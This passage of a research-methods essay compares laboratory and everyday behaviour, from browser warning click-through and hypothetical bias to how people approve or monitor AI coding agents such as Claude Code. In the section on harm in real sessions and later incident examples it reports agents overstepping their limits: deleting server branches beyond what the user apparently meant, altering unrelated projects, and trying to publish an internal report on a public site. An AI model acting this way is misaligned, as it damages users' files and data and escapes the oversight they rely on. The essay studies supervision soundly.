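Researchers can also judge a laboratory result by comparing it with records of everyday behavior. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used telemetry, the usage records that a product collects while people use it for their own purposes. The data covered more than 25 million security warnings, mostly from May and June 2013, and came from Firefox and Chrome users who shared these records.

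The warnings most like the one in the banking experiment appear when a browser can't verify a website's identity. The cause may be an attack, but is often just a badly configured site. Laboratory studies had suggested that most people ignore these warnings, and Akhawe and Felt review two of them. In the first, Sunshine and colleagues had 100 people look up information on websites, including those of their banks. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues later repeated the study with a more representative group. The table compares the rates for bank websites in both studies with the telemetry and the own-account group from the banking experiment.

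| Setting | Warning | Clicked through |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, Sunshine and colleagues | Firefox 3 | 55% |
| Laboratory, Sotirakopoulos and colleagues | Firefox 3.5 | 80% |
| Everyday use, Akhawe and Felt | Firefox in 2013 | 33.0% |
| Everyday use, Akhawe and Felt | Chrome in 2013 | 70.2% |
| Laboratory, own accounts, Schechter and colleagues | Copy of the Internet Explorer 7 warning | 36% |
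| Laboratory, Sunshine and colleagues | Internet Explorer 7 | 90% |
| Laboratory, Sotirakopoulos and colleagues | Internet Explorer 7 | 72% |

For Firefox, the laboratory rates are 22 to 47 percentage points higher than the everyday rate. Being in a laboratory seems to account for part of the difference. In the study by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. These explanations are not entirely reliable, since blaming the laboratory is less embarrassing than admitting carelessness. But they fit the higher rates, and the researchers concluded that the setting had biased both their results and those of the study they were repeating.

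Akhawe and Felt attribute only some of the gap to the laboratory. The layout of the Firefox warning hadn't changed since the earlier studies, but its wording had. Their figure also comes from a small sample of under 11,000 warnings, shown to people testing pre-release versions of Firefox. In both browsers, people on the most experimental versions tended to click through this type of warning more often, so the rate for ordinary Firefox users may have been lower still.

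The websites also differed, since the telemetry covers whatever sites people visited, while the laboratory rates in the table are for banks. In the study by Sunshine and colleagues, people clicked through slightly less often on their bank's website than on the university library's (55% versus 60% for Firefox 3, and 90% versus 100% for Internet Explorer 7). Differences of this size could be due to chance in such a small study. But if people are also a little more careful about their banks in everyday life, comparing rates for the same kind of website would widen the gap between the laboratory and ordinary use.

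### Why two everyday rates can differ

The stakes were real for users of both browsers, but the rate for Chrome, 70.2%, falls within the range that the two laboratory studies reported for Firefox. A researcher who had only the Chrome records might conclude that laboratories give a fair picture of everyday behaviour, which is the opposite of what the Firefox records alone might suggest.

Much of the difference may come from how often the browsers repeated a warning. Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a site's certificate (the file used to verify its identity) and stopped warning about it, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. The same behavior would produce a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox (one click-through from two warnings) and 90% in Chrome (nine from ten).

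Chrome also gave users no option to continue past warnings for certain important sites, such as PayPal. Firefox users had that option but may often have turned back, which would have lowered Firefox's rate. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point difference between the browsers.

The same difficulty would arise with AI agents. A user would approve file writing once if the agent remembered the permission, but might approve it fifty times for the same work if the agent asked every time. Before comparing approval rates from a laboratory with those from a product, researchers need to check that both rates measure the same thing.

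The Internet Explorer rates also differ between laboratories. In all three studies, people saw essentially the same warning while trying to reach their own bank, yet the share who clicked through ranged from 36% to 90%. This 54-point range is about twice the difference between role-players and own-account users. Schechter and colleagues ran their experiment before the final release of Internet Explorer 7, when very few participants had seen such a page, and predicted that people might become complacent once it was common. Their participants had also just seen two other signs of an attack. The unfamiliar page and the earlier signs could each help explain why their rate was so low, regardless of whose account was at stake.

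Records of everyday use also show how quickly people decide. Nearly half of the click-throughs in Chrome came within 1.5 seconds of the warning appearing. In the agent experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds even with the shortest approval prompt, although the volunteers also had to make sense of an unfamiliar task.

### What people say they would do

Some studies ask people how they would respond instead of simulating a task. Sunshine and colleagues did this in an online survey of 409 people. According to Akhawe and Felt, fewer than half said they would continue to a website after seeing a browser warning. In the laboratory study by Sunshine and colleagues, at least 55% clicked through each of the warnings from Firefox 2, Firefox 3 and Internet Explorer 7.

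People in the survey may have overstated their caution, or the laboratory may have made its participants unusually careless. The survey answer is closer to the everyday rate for Firefox than either laboratory result is, but it is far below the everyday rate for Chrome. We can't tell which method was more misleading without knowing how people respond to the same warning on their own computers.

Telemetry records what people did but not why. Someone who clicks through a warning may not have read it, or may know that the site belongs to her employer and is safe. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, addressed this by surveying more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users at the moment they met a real warning, so they could ask about real decisions. They also note that better design had raised the share of people who heed warnings, so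 the percentages from 2013 describe the browsers of that year and not a fixed human tendency.

### Hypothetical and real payments

Economists have compared pretend and real stakes many more times. They often need to value things that have no market price, such as a cleaner river, and one method is to ask people how much they would pay. The difference between the stated amount and what people pay when the money is real is called hypothetical bias.

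Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, combined 28 studies that had used the same method to measure how much people said they would pay and how much they actually paid. Using an open question for one amount and an auction for the other could produce different results for reasons unrelated to whether the money was real. Across the studies' 83 observations, the median ratio of the hypothetical amount to the actual one was 1.35, so in a typical case people who said they would pay $13.50 would actually pay $10.

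That is a smaller bias than many economists had expected. Murphy and colleagues describe a widespread belief that people overstate values by a factor of two or three. But they also found that the ratios were heavily skewed, with a few far above the rest, and a median barely reflects those few. If nine studies found a ratio of 1.3 and a tenth found 10, the median would be 1.3 but the average would be about 2.2.

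A later meta-analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, covers 462 observations from 87 studies and concludes that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. This figure may be larger because of the additional studies or because the paper summarizes skewed data differently. The paper criticizes earlier authors for arbitrarily removing extreme observations, which can change an average a great deal when most of the extremes lie on one side.

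Pretending made people more generous with money in these studies, and probably less careful with a password in the banking experiment. In both cases, they gave less weight to a loss they wouldn't have to bear. The experiment with the mice fits this pattern less well, because people were more willing to press the button when they believed the shocks were real, but those shocks would have hurt the mice and not them.

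The payment studies bear most directly on what an assistant is worth to its users. If students say they would pay $5 a month for an agent that shows them every email before sending it, the evidence suggests they would actually pay less. Dividing by 1.35 would give $3.70 and dividing by two would give $2.50, but neither is a safe estimate, because none of these economists studied such a product. The skew makes correction even riskier, because a researcher who has only the hypothetical answers can't tell whether her case is typical or extreme.

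## How people supervise AI agents in everyday use

Researchers can look at what people did when an agent was working on their own files, instead of asking what they would do. Most published records of this kind come from coding agents such as Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, Claude Code used to ask for the user's approval before doing either. In August 2026, its developer, Anthropic, began to replace these prompts with "auto mode", in which a classifier model, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions and sorts them into those to allow and those to block.

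Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with figures from everyday use and from an experiment. Both concern the same agent, so they allow an unusual comparison between people working on their own projects and people working in an environment created only for a study.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

In everyday use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for tasks. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users approve commands reflexively.

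But very careful users could also approve 97% of prompts if nearly all the prompts were harmless. Suppose users answer 10,000 prompts, 10 of them for dangerous commands, and refuse 300. The approval rate is 97% whether they refuse all 10 dangerous commands and 290 harmless ones they didn't want, or approve all 10 dangerous commands and refuse 300 harmless ones.

More generally, let d be the share of prompts that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous prompts that users refuse, and r the share of harmless prompts that they refuse. The overall refusal rate is dc + (1 − d)r. When d is very small, c makes almost no difference to this rate. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, catching every dangerous command instead of none raises the refusal rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it doesn't estimate d. A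 refusal rate of 3% would prove that users miss dangerous commands only if more than 3% of prompts were dangerous.

The 39% figure for plans doesn't settle the matter either. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or want to add something, so a larger share of plans than of commands probably deserves rejection. The figure does show that Claude Code's users don't approve everything they see.

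An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%. If Anthropic counted prompts the same way both times, refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have improved, or the newer users may have given it different work.

The 97% also leaves out every action that didn't produce a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without approval. Many of these rules allow any script in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly the same as allowing everything. The approval rate therefore partly excludes people who would approve anything, along with many of the most routine commands. The rate depends on when the product shows a prompt, as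 with the browser warnings in Firefox and Chrome.

A programmer may still supervise a session without prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox or reading all its changes later.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure how often people catch a command known to be dangerous, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what the testers knew was a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew the vendor was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

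Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The sample was large enough that chance is a minor concern, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 12% to 16% for the testers' refusal rate.

The more difficult problem is that the testers had no project to lose, so one who recognized the danger could reasonably have approved the command and carried on with the paid task. That approval would look the same in the results as one from someone who hadn't read the prompt. Anthropic doesn't report whether it asked testers afterwards if they had noticed anything. The rate at which they noticed the danger could be higher than the 13.6% refusal rate.

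In another respect, the testers may have had an easier job than people supervising an agent in real use. A command swapped in by a vendor is unlikely to have much to do with the task, whereas Anthropic says that when agents really overreach, it tends to look like reasonable problem-solving. In one example adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a codebase, and copies can exist on a programmer's computer and on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Someone who had just asked for a clean-up might well approve that command even after reading it.

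Testers also refused less often as prompts accumulated, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An experiment with a dozen decisions can't detect this kind of change. The classifier's blocking rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to recognize as dangerous, at least for a model.

The decline is still difficult to interpret. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment for each dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from those who saw the dangerous one early, for example by clicking faster or having longer tasks. Testers may have stopped reading because they got used to the prompts, or because they learned that nothing in the test environment mattered. A programmer working on her own project might also stop reading,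 but she would have more reason to start again after a bad surprise.

The experiment makes Anthropic's interpretation of the 97% more believable, because it shows that large numbers of people can approve an obviously dangerous command. It doesn't show how many would do so in their own projects. The two figures are also hard to compare, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers approved ordinary prompts. If the testers approved 97% of those as well, there would be more reason to think that testers and users treat prompts alike.

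### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic has also compared the harm done in real sessions with manual approval and with auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model then graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a business's live database would score 7.

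Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least this severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the testers, these users had something to lose, so this comparison is more realistic than the experiment.

People chose their own approval mode instead of being randomly assigned one. A programmer responsible for a production database may have kept manual approval because her work was risky, so her sessions could contain more serious harm even if she read the prompts carefully. A session with manual approval can also include commands that the user never saw, because an earlier rule allowed them.

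The figures are also percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often its systems flagged each mode. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, with 100 flagged under manual approval and 300 in auto mode. At the reported rates, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would then have a much lower rate of serious harm among flagged sessions but a slightly higher rate overall. The true flagging rates may be very different, but without them the comparison can't establish which mode is safer.

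The model's grades could add further bias if the model judged what users had requested differently in the two modes. And Anthropic sells the product, which is more attractive if it interrupts people less. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests cause fatigue but wants independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resisting attacks.

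### What changes with experience

How closely people supervise an agent can change as they get used to it, which a single approval rate doesn't capture. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that the agent does before it stops or the user steps in. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

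This is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of vigilance. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing approval, so she has less need to interrupt it. People also interrupt for reasons other than a mistake. According to Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone.

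The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The study included only accounts created after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such enthusiastic users might have preferred auto-approval in their first week too. Following the same people over time would show whether their habits changed or they differed from other users all along. Everyone also began with prompts switched on, and some users may have turned them off as soon as they learned how. Now that auto mode is the default, an increase in sessions without prompts will no longer mean that users have chosen to stop approving actions.

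Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) provide independent records in *SWE-chat*, a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions from programmers who use a logging tool and publish their work in public repositories. In the sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to the rate for Anthropic's newer users. Much more often, they waited for the agent to finish and then objected, which a record of approvals would not show. According to a model's labels, about 46% of prompts were followed by a correction, a rejection or a report of failure.

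People can object often and still miss the errors that matter most. Users objected about as often in sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the code they kept as in other sessions. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines of this code, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, but a programmer can easily complain about a broken button and miss a security flaw in the same code.

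The two sets of records differ in how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, while Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with clarification questions in only about 3% of turns. Baumann and colleagues studied early adopters who had agreed to publish their sessions and who may work differently from programmers in private companies. These rates vary even across real use of the same product, so there is no single set that every laboratory study should match.

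### Checking before and after the agent works

Much of the supervision happens when no prompt is on the screen. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Before a task, the developers restricted what the agent could do, wrote instructions and worked out a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, and said they did most of their checking afterwards, by reading the changes or running tests.

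How much the developers checked depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Many also took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct because it passed a test, or that the agent had followed a plan because the plan was sensible. People in the Magentic-UI studies had predicted that they would check less thoroughly outside the laboratory, and these interviews may show what that looks like.

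For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers supervise their usual agents. Each developer shared their screen and worked for about 40 minutes on a task from their own projects. The researchers identified seven stages of supervision, including planning, waiting, reviewing and fixing the code by hand. Developers also updated the standing instructions that their agents would use in later tasks. The researchers asked for tasks without confidential or personal information, which was sensible but excluded some of the work where an error would matter most.

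Reviewing an agent's code afterwards can't catch every action a user carelessly approved, because the agent may read a password file or send data to another server without leaving a trace in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they check an agent's actions before approving them and its code afterwards. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

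"At least one type" is a low threshold, and some of these developers may be careless only about harmless actions. But developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than the others did, perhaps because heavy users both hear about more incidents and have more prompts to answer. A study that measures only how well people review an agent's finished work could make them look safer than they are.

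### How programmers explain their decisions

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 others to learn why people press "allow". The table shows how the 107 respondents who answered the questions on permission requests said they handle these requests, with several answers allowed.

| Way of handling permission requests | Share of respondents |
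|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Nearly half of respondents said they read carefully, but testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Some respondents probably overstated their care. But the testers may also have been less careful because they had only a vendor's environment to protect, and 30.8% of respondents said they're more careful at work than on personal projects. The survey and the test involved different people and measured different things, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of having something to lose.

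The answers suggest that people check some requests more carefully than others. About three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. If these answers are accurate, an approval rate averaged over all prompts could hide careful reading of the few that matter. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect the real share is higher, since people may not notice or admit such a change.

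Deadlines can make people less careful, which is the opposite of the effect danger has. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work said he or she generated the code without reading anything and shipped it once a test had succeeded. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. These programmers had an employer or a client waiting, so higher stakes gave them a reason to check less, whereas participants who hurry in a laboratory may only get to leave early. Because finishing late has consequences too, adding real consequences to a study won't automatically make participants more cautious.

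### From code to email

Programmers have unusually good tools for supervising an agent. They can run its code, compare it with the previous version and often undo a change before anyone else sees it. Anthropic warns that people may move towards looser supervision more slowly, or in a different way, where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it. A student may easily recognize a wrong email to a professor, but has to read it before the agent sends it.

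Claude Code's users also leave decisions to the agent that someone sending email might want to make. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions and used a model to work out who had made each decision. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A programmer can let the agent choose the commands and then test the result. In an email, how to do it includes the recipient, the tone and the attachments, and the sender is responsible for them. The students in the OpenClaw experiment wanted to see their email even after telling the agent to send it.

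Half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February study came from software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. These figures cover the wider range of agents that customers build on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Even millions of records can therefore contain little evidence about how people supervise an agent that writes to others for them.

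People who let agents run commands may still refuse them access to their email. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9% said they would never grant an agent access to email or other personal information, while only 23.4% ruled out deletion. Respondents were stating what they intended to do, and some may change their minds when an agent offers to clear a full inbox. If most don't, the people who connect their inboxes will be unusually trusting, and their behaviour will be a poor guide to everyone else's.

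Individual incidents show what can go wrong with a person's real files, but not how often. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues about giving an agent access to an entire workspace and asking it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too. It had stayed within its permissions, so someone reading an approval log would have seen nothing wrong, and only the owner of the files could tell that the changes were unwanted.

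In another case, inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. A person might have caught it too, but someone who had already approved a dozen uploads that day could easily have missed the change of destination.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. All the figures in its August post came from Claude Code, so they don't show how well people supervise an agent outside programming. The new default will make that harder to learn from usage records, because the apps will record far fewer of users' decisions to allow or refuse an action.

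## Predicting which way invented documents shift the result

Where no usage records exist, as for most agents that handle email or personal files, a researcher has to predict how results from invented documents would differ from everyday behaviour. People may be more careful with their own files because they have something to lose, but other differences between the two settings make them less careful. Each difference may affect how much people say they trust the agent, how many of its actions they approve, and how many of its errors they catch.

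### Who bears the loss

Someone who will suffer the consequences of an error has a reason to spend time looking for it. The bank customers who used their own accounts were less likely to enter their passwords at the warning page, although the size of the difference was very uncertain.

Experiments on visual search suggest how this might work. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, asked people without medical training to look for cancers in mammograms that rarely contained one. Twenty first read a neutral passage about breast screening, and another 20 read one that stressed the dangers of a wrong diagnosis. The second group missed fewer cancers (d = 0.87, conventionally a large difference) without a detectable rise in false alarms.

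No patient depended on the answers, so reminding people of the consequences of errors may change their behaviour even when nobody can be harmed. But the passage also told people that it was vital to search as well as they could, and some may have just been following that instruction.

People are therefore likely to approve more actions and catch fewer errors with invented documents than with their own. They are also likely to report more trust, since they can easily express confidence in an agent that can't hurt them.

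### Knowing the files

The owner of a calendar knows that she moved Thursday's meeting to Friday. A participant who first saw the calendar ten minutes ago can spot the wrong date only if another document contradicts it and she compares the two.

The closest evidence concerns participants' skill rather than ownership of the files. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. Beginners fixed 17% of theirs, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These percentages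 are rough because the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Owners may skim a file because they think they know what it contains, and researchers often give strangers extra help. In the Python study, for example, participants could reopen a full list of requirements at any time, whereas a person's own requirements may not all be written down. Still, strangers should miss more of the errors that only background knowledge reveals, and so approve more wrong actions. They may also trust the agent more, because an error they don't notice can't lower their opinion of it. People rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix a silent defect.

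### Privacy and the people in the files

Before the OpenClaw sessions, 14 of the 20 students listed the privacy of their files or accounts as a concern. Pochampally and colleagues report that several were uneasy when the agent read unrelated financial documents while searching for a tuition deadline, even though the documents were mock ones. A real inbox might also contain a friend's medical news or a colleague's salary, and neither person has agreed to let an agent read it.

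This evidence is thin because it comes from worries people expressed, not from choices they made about real files. It suggests that people will more readily let an agent read and share invented files than their own, and will say they trust it more. They should be about as likely to notice a wrong date in either case. But with invented files, they may overlook an improper disclosure that only someone who knows the people involved would recognize as embarrassing.

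### Wanting the work done

Outside a study, the user wants what the agent is producing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person overseeing an agent not be someone who benefits when its output is approved, because the benefit gives them a reason not to intervene. A student who needs an extension by tonight and has an agent email the request is both the overseer and the person who benefits. A paid participant given the same task may also want to finish quickly, but she doesn't need the email to be sent.

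Everyday users also have other things to do. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* reports an experiment in which participants' only task was to classify vessels with automated help. It cautions that operators in the field often divide their attention, and when busy may stop tracking a system's reliability and fall back on earlier judgements. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks, and when they are at the end of a shift. Someone using an agent on a weekday evening may meet all three conditions. People may even choose to rely on a system they know is flawed, since *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that they often use flawed automation to save mental effort for other tasks.

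Before the Python study, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked, and said that rushing made them less careful. Another said they wouldn't directly use the AI's output for a high-priority task. Having their own goal can therefore lead users to check more if they worry mainly about a bad result, or less if they worry mainly about finishing late.

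A participant with no other work should catch more errors and approve fewer actions than she would at home. This is the opposite of the prediction for losses. Her stated trust could be higher or lower, since busy people may rely on an agent they don't trust.

### Rare errors

Four of the six tasks in the Python study began with faulty code, and errors are common in most other experiments on agents too. In everyday use, dangerous actions are probably rare, and psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, which Kunar and colleagues describe, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

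In signal detection theory, a person can miss a target because she can't distinguish it from its surroundings (low sensitivity) or because she needs a lot of evidence before she will report one (a strict criterion). Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), but their sensitivity didn't reliably change (g = 0.13, −0.11 to 0.37). If approval prompts work the same way, a user who rarely sees a dangerous command could still tell it from a safe one, but would need more evidence before refusing it.

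Inattention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of trials contained a target. They attributed the misses when targets were rare mainly to wandering attention.

These experiments may exaggerate how much rarity matters in daily life. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when researchers told people after every trial whether they had been right, which seldom happens outside a laboratory. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished.

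The effect does occur outside the laboratory, though. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work, even though that is when a missed cancer can harm a patient, so the higher stakes evidently didn't compensate for the other differences. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since a special session differs from a working day in other ways.

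Rewards can offset some of the effect. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that people missed fewer rare targets when those targets earned more points than common ones, but how often a target appeared still mattered more than its reward. The points only bought entries in a £25 lottery, so a larger reward might do more.

### Repetition and complacency

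People may also become less attentive as they answer more prompts, even if errors stay just as rare. The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers is consistent with this.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a decline among 360 experts reading mammograms from more than a million women in the English screening programme. The experts' cancer detection rate didn't fall when they read as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. They sped up, from 74 seconds per case at the start to about 55 by the 200th, and called back fewer healthy women for unnecessary tests. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue that laboratory studies of vigilance are unrealistic because participants know that a miss will harm nobody.

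This doesn't contradict the finding by Evans and colleagues. Cancers were rare throughout each session, so rarity could have increased misses from the start without making them more frequent later. But the result may not apply to approval prompts. Looking for cancer is the experts' job, and they chose their own pace and breaks, whereas prompts interrupt people who are trying to do something else.

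Users may also monitor an agent less because it usually works. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as monitoring an automated system so little that performance suffers. Researchers have observed it in both experts and novices, and it is more likely with highly reliable systems. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes an extreme case, in which operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

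Agents are far less reliable than that. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), OpenClaw completed 42% of its errands, though the researchers were comparing it with an agent they had built themselves, which completed 71%. Frequent failures might keep users alert, but perhaps not for long. In the Python study, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. The 11 tasks came from six people, so this difference needs replication.

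People should catch a larger share of the errors, approve fewer actions and report less trust in a short session with many errors than over weeks of using a mostly reliable agent. The difference should be smaller if the agent often fails visibly in everyday use too.

### Knowing that researchers are watching

Demand characteristics can push results either way, depending on what participants think the study is about. Participants who think it tests their vigilance may hunt for errors, while those who think the researchers are proud of a new agent may let it work and rate it generously. *Context-aware Code Summary Generation* (2024) cites work by Dell and colleagues on the bias that arises when participants know the experimenter has a stake in a system. Participants may also expect a new interface to be better just because it is new, as *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer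 Interaction* (2022) points out.

The problem remains when studies record behaviour instead of asking for ratings. *From Perception to Action* (2026), a study of a chatbot with a low-energy mode, acknowledges that participants may have chosen this mode more often because they guessed the study's purpose.

The effect may be smaller than researchers fear. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson, with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis didn't change the treatment effects. This is reassuring for experiments that compare two designs, but less so for approval rates, because pressure to please could raise them in both groups.

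Participants who have no wish to please the researchers may still believe that the researchers will prevent any harm. Some people who clicked through browser warnings in a laboratory said they had felt safe there. This belief should lead participants to approve more actions, report more trust in the assistant and check its work less. They could hold it even in a study that uses their own files, since they may reasonably assume that a university has made a backup.

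### Choosing the tasks, and searching real folders

In everyday use, people choose which tasks to give an agent, but in studies researchers usually assign them. A student who would never let an agent write to her professor doesn't appear in records of people using agents for email. In a laboratory she has to do the task anyway, and may give the agent a low rating. After the OpenClaw sessions, 9 of the 20 students said they would use the agent only for low-risk personal tasks, while 7 would use it for many everyday ones. Assigned tasks should therefore lower average trust and approvals, and may make people check more closely. Evidence on individual choices is limited. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* covers tasks that people chose themselves, but its Reddit data can't be used to link several posts to one user, so it recommends interviews or diary studies that follow the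 same person.

Real archives are also larger and messier than invented ones. A folder may hold five drafts of an assignment, two of them called "final". *AcademiClaw* (2026) collected 80 tasks from students' real academic work and reports that these tasks exposed failures and safety risks that lighter tests miss. Because the tasks were chosen to be difficult, the results don't show how much disorder contributed to those problems.

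An agent would probably make more errors in a real archive, and users who noticed them would trust it less. But each error would be harder to confirm, because the owner of ten thousand emails may not know where to look, whereas a participant can reread ten invented documents in a few minutes. A small, tidy set of invented documents should therefore increase both stated trust and the share of errors that people catch. The effect on approvals is unclear, because people using a real archive would have more reasons to refuse but would find them harder to spot.

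### The predictions together

The table shows how each feature of a typical study with invented documents should change the results, compared with everyday use of a mostly reliable agent.

| Feature of the study | Stated trust | Actions approved | Share of errors caught | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants lose nothing from an error | Higher | Higher | Lower | Moderate, mostly from online banking and visual search |
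| They don't know the files | Higher | Higher | Lower | Indirect, from programming skill |
| The files contain no real private information | Higher | Higher | Little change, except for improper disclosures | Thin, from stated concerns |
| They don't need the result and have no other work | Unclear | Lower | Higher | Indirect, from other kinds of automation |
| The session is short and errors are common | Lower | Lower | Higher | Strong for rarity in visual search, mixed for repetition |
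| They know researchers are watching | Usually higher | Either | Either | Mixed |
| They expect researchers to prevent harm | Higher | Higher | Lower | Thin, from what participants said |
| Researchers assign the tasks | Lower | Lower | Possibly higher | Thin |
| The archive is small and tidy | Higher | Unclear | Higher | Thin |

Counting the entries in a column won't give the overall direction, because the effects differ in size and some depend on each other. For example, a person who knows her files well may need less time to check them, so competing work may matter less to her. The table is more useful for examining a particular study. If a study's participants supervised an agent for ten minutes and half its actions were harmful, there is strong reason to expect people to detect errors less reliably in everyday use, because errors are rarer there, even though people would have more to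 lose.

### Are the objections a minimum?

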